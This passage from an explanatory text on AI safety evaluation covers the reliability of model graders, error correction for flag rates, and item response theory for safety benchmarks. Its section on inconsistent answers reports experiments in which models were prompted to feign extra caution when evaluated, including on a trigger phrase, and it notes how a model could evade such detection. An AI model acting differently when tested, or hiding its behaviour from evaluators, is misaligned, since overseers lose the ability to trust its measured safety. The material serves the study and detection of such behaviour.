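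The biology rubric was already a checklist of up to 22 items, and the single-rubric method asked about all of them at once, so these results don't show that broad rubrics are better than checklists. Asking about each item separately seemed to help the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

On the biology answers, GPT-4.1 also did better than three people without advanced training in biology, whose average error was 0.187. The difference was statistically significant in a simple regression, but when Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, it shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. The smaller figure probably compares the model with only one of the three people, because such a regression needs one grader as its reference. The regression's baseline error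 was 0.137, so if that was this person's error, the other two would have averaged about 0.21.

Three people are too few to represent non-experts in general, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.080 or more. The study gives fairly good evidence that a cheap model can replace untrained graders on this kind of checklist, but it can't show that the model matches a second expert.

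The graders are also old. GPT-4.1 came out in early 2025, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Newer graders are probably more capable, but they have to grade longer and more sophisticated answers.

### Consistent graders and accurate graders

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether graders are consistent. They collected answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and other obvious harms. They then translated everything into five more languages. Six model graders answered yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether the answer was safe.

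On the advice, a grader called Command-A gave the same safety verdict in 98.67% of comparisons between languages, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Together the two figures imply that it called only about 13 of the 1,800 versions unsafe and seldom flagged the same answer in two languages. On the obvious harms, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched slightly less often, at 94.67%, but its alpha was 0.80 because it flagged far more answers and was fairly consistent about which ones. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict to every piece of advice in every language, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but provided no information.

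Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which verdicts were right. Some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translation. Still, their results show that percent agreement can be as misleading for model graders as for human ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four specialized safety graders. Earlier tests had found that such graders agreed closely with people, but this study used answers from other models and to different styles of request. When the researchers balanced the set so that half the answers were harmful, many of the accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. One grader correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

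The answers were unusually hard to grade, however. A different grader had already flagged all of them as harmful, so the set contained few plain refusals, which are easy to grade. People labelled only 1,437 of the answers (about 22%) as harmful. The labelling rule may also have mattered. It counted any apparent attempt to comply with a harmful request as harmful, even if the content was wrong or useless, and a grader built around a different definition would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

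The three studies are compatible because they measured different things. Dev and colleagues measured average distance from expert scores, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured consistency, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured accuracy on answers that had already triggered one grader. Suppose a set contains 900 plain refusals and 100 ambiguous answers. A grader that grades every refusal correctly and guesses on the rest will be right 95% of the time overall and 50% of the time on the ambiguous answers.

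The two studies also used different graders. The responses to harmful requests in the RAND study and those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* both came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. But the specialized graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are older or smaller models than GPT-4.1, and on the RAND set an older specialized grader had an error of 0.346, compared with 0.098 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 might have done much better than chance on the hard answers too, but this would need to be tested. Evaluators should report a grader's accuracy on ambiguous answers separately, because those are the answers that require a grader.

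### Severity, self-preference and length

Model graders differ in severity, as human graders do. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice in Vishnubhotla's study unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other graders were much more lenient. An evaluator who replaces a lenient grader with a strict one between two releases could therefore mistake the change of grader for a decline in safety. The evaluator can easily avoid this by running the new grader on the old transcripts as well, so that the same grader has scored both models.

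Self-preference is a more awkward problem, because developers often use their own models to grade their own models. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that language models tend to give inflated scores to their own text.

A model that grades its own answers higher than another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better, so the evaluator has to compare its scores with experts' scores. Suppose experts give each model's answers an average of 3.0, while the grader gives its own answers 3.6 and the other model's 3.2. Its scores are too high by 0.6 points for its own answers and by 0.2 for the other model's, and the difference of 0.4 is its self-preference. Subtracting a constant to correct for the grader's severity would not change this difference.

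Li and colleagues summarize other research which found that graders tend to favour long, elaborate and fluent answers. Real graders also show something similar to the apology shortcut in the broken-search example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Evaluators can test for these biases as they would with human raters, by editing an answer and comparing the scores of the two versions. The test is easier with a model, because it can score the second version without remembering the first.

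The range of a scale can affect how well models' scores agree with people's. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All the raters could use fractions, so a wider range didn't allow finer distinctions. The average scores of the models and the students agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale.

The 0 to 100 scale did not come last, as it would have if wider scales were always worse, so the result doesn't support a general rule about scale length. The best scale also varied between types of task. Some models' relative judgements changed when only the scale changed, mostly on open-ended questions about quality, so an evaluator who converts a 0 to 10 rubric into a 0 to 5 one should validate the grader again instead of just halving its scores.

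### Panels of models

Using several graders can reduce these biases if the graders don't all make the same mistakes. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 90% of the time, and the evaluator will have paid three times as much for the accuracy of a single grader.

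Real graders do share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four graders were nearly unanimous about the answers to some requests and still mostly wrong. One grader was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Models from different companies may learn from similar text and react to the same superficial signs of harm, so coming from different companies is weak evidence that they err independently. Evaluators can measure the overlap by checking how often a second grader misgrades the answers that the first misgraded. They should also have people review some of the unanimous verdicts, because experts who see only the disagreements will miss the errors that all the graders share.

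### When experts hardly agree

Checklists require relatively little judgement from a grader. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested much broader judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that people would match the labels 77% of the time.

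Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals to produce the labels, but their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% for the revised judgements that the researchers were highly confident in. The final test also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. These steps removed a lot of noise but also the close calls, so the 77% overstates how well experts agree about typical proposals.

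Fable 5's result may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed on each of 92 pairs, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by about as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

Baig and colleagues also found recognizable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, deleting the question raised accuracy by 17 points, so giving a grader more context can make it less accurate.

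Models released after Fable 5 did not outscore it. Like every other model tested, they scored within two standard deviations of chance. General progress in AI evidently doesn't guarantee progress in this kind of grading.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection has some merit, since the schedule gave the researchers about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A grader that disagrees with hurried experts may sometimes be right about something they missed, and agreement statistics can't distinguish those cases from the grader's mistakes.

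### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct the rate it reports. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.95, and 1% of 10,000 answers are truly unsafe:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
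| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.85% of answers as unsafe, almost six times the true rate. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. As with human raters, false alarms outnumber real failures when unsafe answers are rare.

In general, if π is the true rate, the observed rate p is

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term counts unsafe answers that the grader catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for π gives the correction:

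π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, as it should.

In practice the evaluator has only estimates of the two error rates. In this example, small errors in specificity affect the corrected rate far more than errors in sensitivity do. If sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would only change to 1.1%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
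|---|---|
| 0.94 | −0.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 2.2% |

A negative rate is impossible and means that the assumed specificity would produce more false alarms than there are flags. If experts had labelled 200 safe answers to estimate a specificity of 0.95, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.92 to 0.98, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.4%. Reducing the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.25 percentage points would take about 10,000 labelled safe answers, even if everything else were known exactly.

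Checking the flags takes far fewer expert labels, 1,085 in total. Experts could read all 585 flagged answers, of which they would confirm 90 as unsafe, and then a random 500 of the answers that the grader passed, where they would probably find no failures. Finding none would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that at most 0.6% of the passed answers are unsafe, or about 56 in all. The true rate of unsafe answers in the set would then be between 0.9% and about 1.5%.

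*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flags that are right. In the example this gives 0.9%, because it leaves out the ten failures the grader missed. The share also depends on the true rate, so an evaluator can't reuse it for another model. If 10% of a model's answers were unsafe, two thirds of the same grader's flags would be right, compared with 15% when the rate is 1%.

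Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the true rate in this way, but they can change with the style of the answers. Suppose a second model is unsafe 2% of the time, and the grader's specificity on its polished answers is 0.97. The observed rate would be 4.7%, lower than the first model's 5.85%, although the second model is unsafe twice as often. An evaluator who corrected the second model's rate using the grader's error rates on the first model would get a result below zero. Comparing two models therefore requires expert labels for both.

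## Item response models for tasks and graders

Even with a perfect grader, some items provide more information about a model than others. One scenario may separate honest models from dishonest ones while another barely does, but a simple total gives both the same weight. Item response theory (IRT) uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate the test-takers' levels and the items' properties together. Exams such as the GRE use it to give comparable scores to people who answered different questions.

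### From a pass/fail table to a curve

Suppose six models face four scenarios from the broken-search test, and a model passes a scenario if it tells the user plainly that the search failed.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
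| D | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| E | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| F | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 |

Scenario 1 is easy and scenario 4 is hard. Three models passed scenario 2 and three passed scenario 3, but those that passed scenario 2 are the top half of the table, while those that passed scenario 3 are A, D and F. Passing scenario 2 therefore seems to be better evidence of a model's general candour than passing scenario 3.

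The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) turns these impressions into numbers:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's level, here its tendency to be candid, on a scale where the average model is usually 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that level.

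Six models are far too few to estimate these values, so suppose a much larger group has produced them:

| Scenario | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

The curves for scenarios 2 and 3 cross at 50% when θ is 0. Between θ = −1 and θ = 1, the curve for scenario 2 rises from 12% to 88%, while the curve for scenario 3 rises only from 38% to 62%.

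The evaluator then estimates each model's θ as the value that makes its results most probable. Models C and D both passed two scenarios, but C's estimate is 0.6 and D's is −0.6, because C passed the scenario that discriminates better. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that such differences are easy to misinterpret if the theory behind the score is not stated.

C gets no credit for the difficulty of the items it passed. When all models answer the same items, a 2PL estimate depends only on the summed discriminations of the items a model passes, which is 3 for C and 1.5 for D. A model that passed only the hard scenario 4 would get the same estimate as one that passed only the easy scenario 1. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, since passing half of a hard set earns a higher estimate than passing half of an easy one.

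The weights also don't reflect how much harm a failure does. If the user in scenario 3 were asking about a drug overdose, an evaluator might reasonably care more about D's pass than about C's.

### Item information and adaptive testing

The information that an item provides about a model at level θ is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information is largest when P is one half, because we learn little from a result that was almost certain in advance. For a model at level 0, scenario 2 has information of 4 × 0.25 = 1, and scenario 3 has 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Sixteen items like scenario 3 would therefore provide as much information as one like scenario 2.

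If a model's results on different items are independent once its level is known, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is

SE = 1 / √(total information)

The four scenarios have a total information of 1.08 at C's estimated level, so the standard error of that estimate is 0.96. The gap of 1.2 between C and D could easily be due to chance. Twenty items like scenario 2 would give a standard error of 0.22 for a model at level 0 but 0.84 for a model at level 2, because a model that candid would pass nearly all of them.

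Computerized adaptive testing uses information to choose the items. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for the model's level and picks the item with the most information there, which is scenario 2. If the model passes, the estimate rises to about 0.5, where scenario 4 is the most informative remaining item. If it fails, the estimate falls to about −0.5 and scenario 1 comes next. These early estimates include a prior, an assumption that most models are near the average. Without one, a single pass would imply an infinitely high level. The test ends when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

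### Grades and severe graders

Many safety rubrics have more than two grades. In 1969 the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published the graded response model, which gives each item one curve for every step up the scale:

P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Suppose the broken-search grades are 0 for invented results, 1 for a vague answer and 2 for a candid one, with a = 1.5, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 0.5. A model at level 0 then has an 82% chance of at least a 1 and a 32% chance of a 2, so it invents results 18% of the time, is vague 50% of the time and is candid the other 32%. The thresholds can be any distance apart, whereas an evaluator who averages the grades treats the steps between them as equal.

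According to *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a paper on rubrics for open-ended tasks, an item with three well-separated grades can carry up to twice as much total information as a pass/fail item with the same discrimination. The extra grade helps only if graders can reliably tell the grades apart.

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, adds the grader. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in which all items discriminate equally. For pass/fail items,

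log-odds of a pass = θ − b − c

where c is the grader's severity. (With several grades, the formula gives the log-odds of each grade against the one below and subtracts an extra term for that step.)

Suppose two models, both at capability level 1, each answer 100 chemistry tasks of difficulty 0. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 scores the first model's answers, and a severe grader with a severity of 1 scores the second's. The log-odds of passing a task are 1.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, so the first passes 82% of the tasks and the second passes 50%. If a score of 60% triggers extra safeguards, only the first model gets them. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a severe grader makes a model look less capable and therefore safer than it is. In the broken-search test, a severe grader would make the model look more dishonest.

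No statistical method can separate a model's ability from its grader's severity if each grader scores only one model, because a weak model with a lenient grader can produce the same scores as a strong model with a severe one. The graders need to score some of the same answers. If the severe grader also scored the first model's answers and passed 50% where the lenient grader had passed 82%, the difference in severity would be 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Adding 1.5 to the second model's log-odds would raise its pass rate from 50% to 82%, the same as the first model's.

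The correction assumes that a grader is equally severe with every model. If a grader favours polite answers or its own answers, this assumption fails, and the evaluator has to estimate a separate severity for each combination of grader and model.

### Rewording a grader's prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treated the answers being graded, rather than models, as the test-takers and different wordings of the grader's prompt as the items. This largely avoids the shortage of models, since an evaluator can collect hundreds of answers.

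Each prompt had four versions: the original, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, graded summaries, dialogues, answers to users and generated images with each version. Choi and colleagues then fitted the graded response model, estimating one quality level for each answer and separate discrimination and thresholds for each wording.

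They measured stability by calculating how much estimated quality varied among answers with the same grade, then checking how much this figure changed between wordings. A coefficient of variation of 0.10 or less counted as stable. They also calculated marginal reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't due to uncertainty, and wanted at least 0.70.

No grader met both standards on all the criteria. GPT-4o met them on six of the 14 text criteria, and every grader was unstable on the image criteria. All seven graders had low reliability, from 0.34 to 0.53, when judging whether a line of dialogue was understandable, a criterion with only two grades.

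Detailed instructions often made graders more stable. GPT-4o's coefficient for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Choi and colleagues recommend both changes, but adding the reasoning request to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o mini less stable on all five dialogue criteria. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability for naturalness to at least 0.91 for every grader.

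On the image criteria, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the graders' scores were almost uncorrelated with people's. A mistake that a grader makes with all four wordings counts as part of the answer's quality, as does a bias that raters share.

Choi and colleagues did not test safety rubrics, and their stability figure could miss the fault that matters most for a cut score. If a typo made the grader mark every answer one grade lower, the grader would still group the answers the same way, except at the bottom of the scale. The figure would hardly change, but every model's total would drop. A safety evaluator who repeats the experiment should therefore also compare the thresholds, or just the average grades, between wordings. The score should not yet be used to decide a release if a few typos can move a model across the cut score.

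### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to safety on the largest scale so far. They collected answers from 192 language models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, and scored each answer by its benchmark's prescribed method. They dropped 188 items that lacked valid answers or on which every model scored the same, then fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark.

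This gave each model eight estimated levels, one per benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, a factor analysis of these levels found that one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These are shares of the variance in the benchmark estimates, not in the thousands of individual answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks that depended most on them:

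| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity |
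| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm in health questions | Text matching |

The first factor is the most convincing. Estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An average of all eight benchmarks therefore counts refusal several times and partly cancels it.

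Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging removes the cancellation. A random sample of 25 items then predicted the models' ranking on the full set with a rank correlation of 0.82, up from 0.65. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it is hardly a better measure of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks measure different things.

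The other two factors are less certain. Some of the statistical criteria pointed to two factors rather than three, and the researchers consider only the existence of at least two well established. The factors also match the scoring methods exactly. Language models graded all four refusal-strictness benchmarks and none of the others, and only the two contextual-harm benchmarks used text matching. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a correlation between two tests can come from a shared method. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same grader would show how much of the factor structure remains.

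### Few models, many of them related

The most serious objection to using IRT on AI systems is that there are too few unrelated models. The 2PL has two parameters for every item, and if an item happens to separate the observed models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit because a steeper curve always fits better. An evaluator who then selects the items with the highest estimated discrimination will mostly select items that separated those models well by chance.

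Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models at random into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. Without priors, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors that treat extreme values as unlikely, they kept 68% and 76%.

The priors clearly help, but the remaining loss matters because information depends on the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has only 46% of the peak information it seemed to have. Standard errors based on such items would be about a third too small.

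Splitting the models at random is also an easy test, because both halves contain models from the same families. Of the 192 models, 36 came from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google. If related models share a quirk, an item that detects it will discriminate well in both halves. Keeping each developer's models in the same half would be a harder and more useful test. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which uses IRT as a baseline for judging how similarly models behave, likewise found that conclusions depend on which models are compared.

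Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that traditional methods can become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones can give unreliable item parameters and rankings if few AI models are tested or their abilities are not normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. It also follows their advice to generate artificial answers from the fitted model, fit it again, and see whether the original parameters come back. Failing this check is a good reason to distrust the fit, but passing it is weaker evidence because the artificial test-takers are unrelated and obey the 2PL by construction.

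An evaluator who uses IRT with a small group of models should at least add priors, keep families together when splitting the data, and report how much the estimates change when different models are left out. The item parameters will also need updating. The newest Claude models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and every current model may pass an item that separated models of that generation.

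### Short and adaptive tests

Two studies tested whether item response theory (IRT) can shorten safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which combined IRT with adaptive testing for capability benchmarks. The researchers applied the method to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared how the ten ranked on the short test and the full one.

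On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91, a 99.9% reduction in test length. On four other benchmarks, adaptive tests reached 0.90 with at least 80% fewer items. But random items did just as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items reached 0.90 and 3,000 adaptively chosen ones reached only 0.82.

The small number of models may partly explain the failure. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for SafetyBench and set aside ten, so they calibrated 11,435 items on just 19. With so few models, many of the high discrimination estimates were probably flukes. But there must be another cause, because the biology questions from another benchmark, WMDP, also had only 19 calibration models, and adaptive testing had a small advantage over random selection there.

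Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured error in predicting the full score, which is more relevant to a cut score than ranking is. The rank correlation among ten models can still be 0.90 when one model falls three places and two other pairs of neighbours swap. With ten adaptive items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. Adaptive testing therefore did help on HarmBench in this study, and the larger group of models, the priors and the different measure of success could all have contributed to that result.

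The advantage of adaptive selection disappeared as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. For an average of all eight, 25 adaptive items had about the same error as 55 random ones, and ranked the models about as well as 75 to 100 random ones.

Most of the advertised savings of 97% to 99% therefore come from asking fewer questions, which an evaluator can do without IRT. For the average of all eight, adaptive selection then cuts the number of questions to about half if the evaluator needs the score, and to a third or a quarter if only the ranking matters. Fixed 25-item tests for the three factors had mixed results too. The refusal strictness test had clearly less error than a random test (0.047 against 0.062), but the contextual harm test was hardly better (0.065 against 0.067).

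Halving the number of items saves a lot when experts grade each answer or each task takes an agent several hours, but very little for multiple-choice questions. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 running 29 models through all of SafetyBench and WMDP's biology questions. They did not test agents. They also reduced graded answers to safe or unsafe, so their method can't distinguish a mildly unsafe answer from a dangerous one.

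### Checking for inconsistent answers

IRT can also flag a model whose answers don't fit together. Take only scenarios 1 and 4 from the broken-search test. A model that passes the easy one and fails the hard one gets an estimate of 0, and so does a model that does the reverse. At that level, the first pattern has a probability of 67% and the second only 3%. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a whole set of answers is:

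l_z = (log-likelihood of the answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

A strongly negative value means that the model failed items it should have passed and passed items it should have failed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for sandbagging, although in their experiment the models pretended to be safer rather than less capable. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every item in some runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in others. The researchers set the statistic's threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models.

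| When the model became cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category | 28 of 31 |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 |
| On every item | 11 of 31 |

The person-fit check missed most of the models that were cautious throughout, because they answered like a consistently stricter model. To catch them, the researchers gave each model a 40-item test and compared its estimated level with an earlier record. This comparison flagged 84% of those runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each type.

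The second check needs a record of how the model behaves when it isn't faking its behaviour. A new model that recognizes every test and behaves well on all of them never provides one, so neither check would catch it. The cheating was also crude, and a model that had learned in training to hide its behaviour could spread its false answers to fit the expected pattern.

If few models cheat, false alarms will outnumber correct flags, as they do when unsafe answers are rare. A flag is therefore a reason to read a model's answers but doesn't prove deception.

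The researchers also compared individual answers to check whether an online service had quietly replaced one model with another. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models from 500 answers each. When they collected answers again from an unchanged model, the verdict typically changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. TruthfulQA's scoring method is sensitive to small changes in wording near its pass mark, so the verdicts from a single run are noisy for many items.

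### When a simple mean is better

If every model has answered the same items, the mean score is usually good enough for ranking them. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between mean scores and IRT estimates on all six benchmarks. Theory also supports using the mean when all items discriminate equally, as in the Rasch model, because the total score then contains all the information the answers provide about a model's level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks with one statistical test, but a stricter criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored equal discrimination on seven.

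A mean score also lets the evaluator choose how much each item counts. Adaptive tests avoid items that nearly every model passes, including any meant to detect a rare but disastrous failure. IRT assumes that a higher level of the measured trait always makes a pass more likely. This doesn't suit behaviour such as refusal, because a model can refuse too often as well as too rarely.

IRT becomes more useful when models have answered different items. If one model skips the hardest tasks, its mean will be too high, and an estimate that accounts for difficulty can correct for this. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated this situation and found that rankings based on simple averages got worse as more results were missing. However, its data were generated from the 2PL, which favoured IRT, and it included only 8 to 12 systems. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT for expensive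 benchmarks that evaluators will use repeatedly, and running the full benchmark for a single evaluation or a short test.

Evaluators who publish a mean can still use item statistics to look for faults. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook describes research in which up to 84% of the items flagged for unusual statistics had real errors, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or grading bugs. In an evaluation with a dozen models and forty scenarios, rereading the few items with the most unusual statistics is probably a better use of time than estimating eighty item parameters.

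## Whether a safety score measures what its name says

Item statistics can expose faulty questions, but a test made of sound questions may still measure something other than what its name says. Evaluators can investigate this by checking whether the items depend on a single attribute and whether they work the same way for models from different developers. They can also check whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of other things, and predict an outcome that matters.

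Benchmark designers seldom do all of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of validity, and an argument that the tasks resembled real ones was enough to count. About 35% were compared with a similar benchmark, 31% were compared with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often measured contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

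Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52, so these percentages are approximate. The gap between 53% and 16% is still too large for coding errors to explain easily.

### One dimension or several

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether the score on HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests, measures a single attribute. They call this attribute harmful refusal and define it as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. They used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford project that runs the same safety tests on many models. Three other datasets in the project might have measured the same attribute, but nearly every model passed nearly every item in them.

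The HarmBench data covered 81 models and 398 items. Of these items, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. If a single tendency explains the results, one level per model should predict passes and failures about as well as several levels do. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, fitted various item response models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits and measured the predictions by log-loss:

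log-loss = average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A lower log-loss is better. The models passed 67% of the items, so a forecaster who gave every result a 67% chance of a pass would have a log-loss of about 0.63.

| Item response model | Dimensions | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL (all items discriminate equally) | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 3PL (2PL plus a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
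| 2PL, items not grouped in advance | 2 to 10 | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| 1PL, items grouped by type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, items grouped by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, items grouped by subject | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-dimensional 2PL predicted better than the best one-dimensional model in all five splits, with a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322. This corresponds to a rise from 72% to 77% in the geometric mean probability given to the actual result. Seven dimensions predicted hardly any better than three and needed many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues preferred three.

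The 0.470 is odd. The 1PL is just a 2PL with all discriminations equal, so a properly fitted 2PL should match the visible results at least as well. It might still predict the hidden results worse, because its extra parameters can fit noise. But the paper's fit statistics imply that the 2PL also did much worse on the visible results, with a log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31 for the 1PL, so the fitting procedure probably failed.

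Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore exaggerate the case for several dimensions. Stewart and colleagues avoided this by using the 3PL as their one-dimensional comparison, although the 3PL may also not have reached its best fit. The main finding still holds in the 1PL, which gives a cleaner test because it has the same form in both versions. Its log-loss fell from 0.330 with one dimension to 0.263 with three.

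Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorized in training, not only on whether it recognizes a harmful request. The models' estimated levels on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but their levels on copyright correlated at only 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two. This shrank the gap from 0.064 to 0.015, though two dimensions still gave a lower log-loss in every split. An evaluator should report copyright separately, but combining direct and contextual requests loses much less information.

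Even the small remaining gap may partly come from similarities between related models. The 81 models include versions of the same model with and without extended thinking, and with and without an added safety filter. Because the splits hid individual results rather than whole models, one version's visible answers could help predict another's hidden answers. An extra dimension might then capture quirks shared by related models rather than a second kind of refusal.

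### Items that favour one developer's models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when groups with the same overall level score differently on it. School examiners use DIF to look for questions that are unfairly hard for, say, girls or non-native speakers. For AI models, the natural grouping is by developer.

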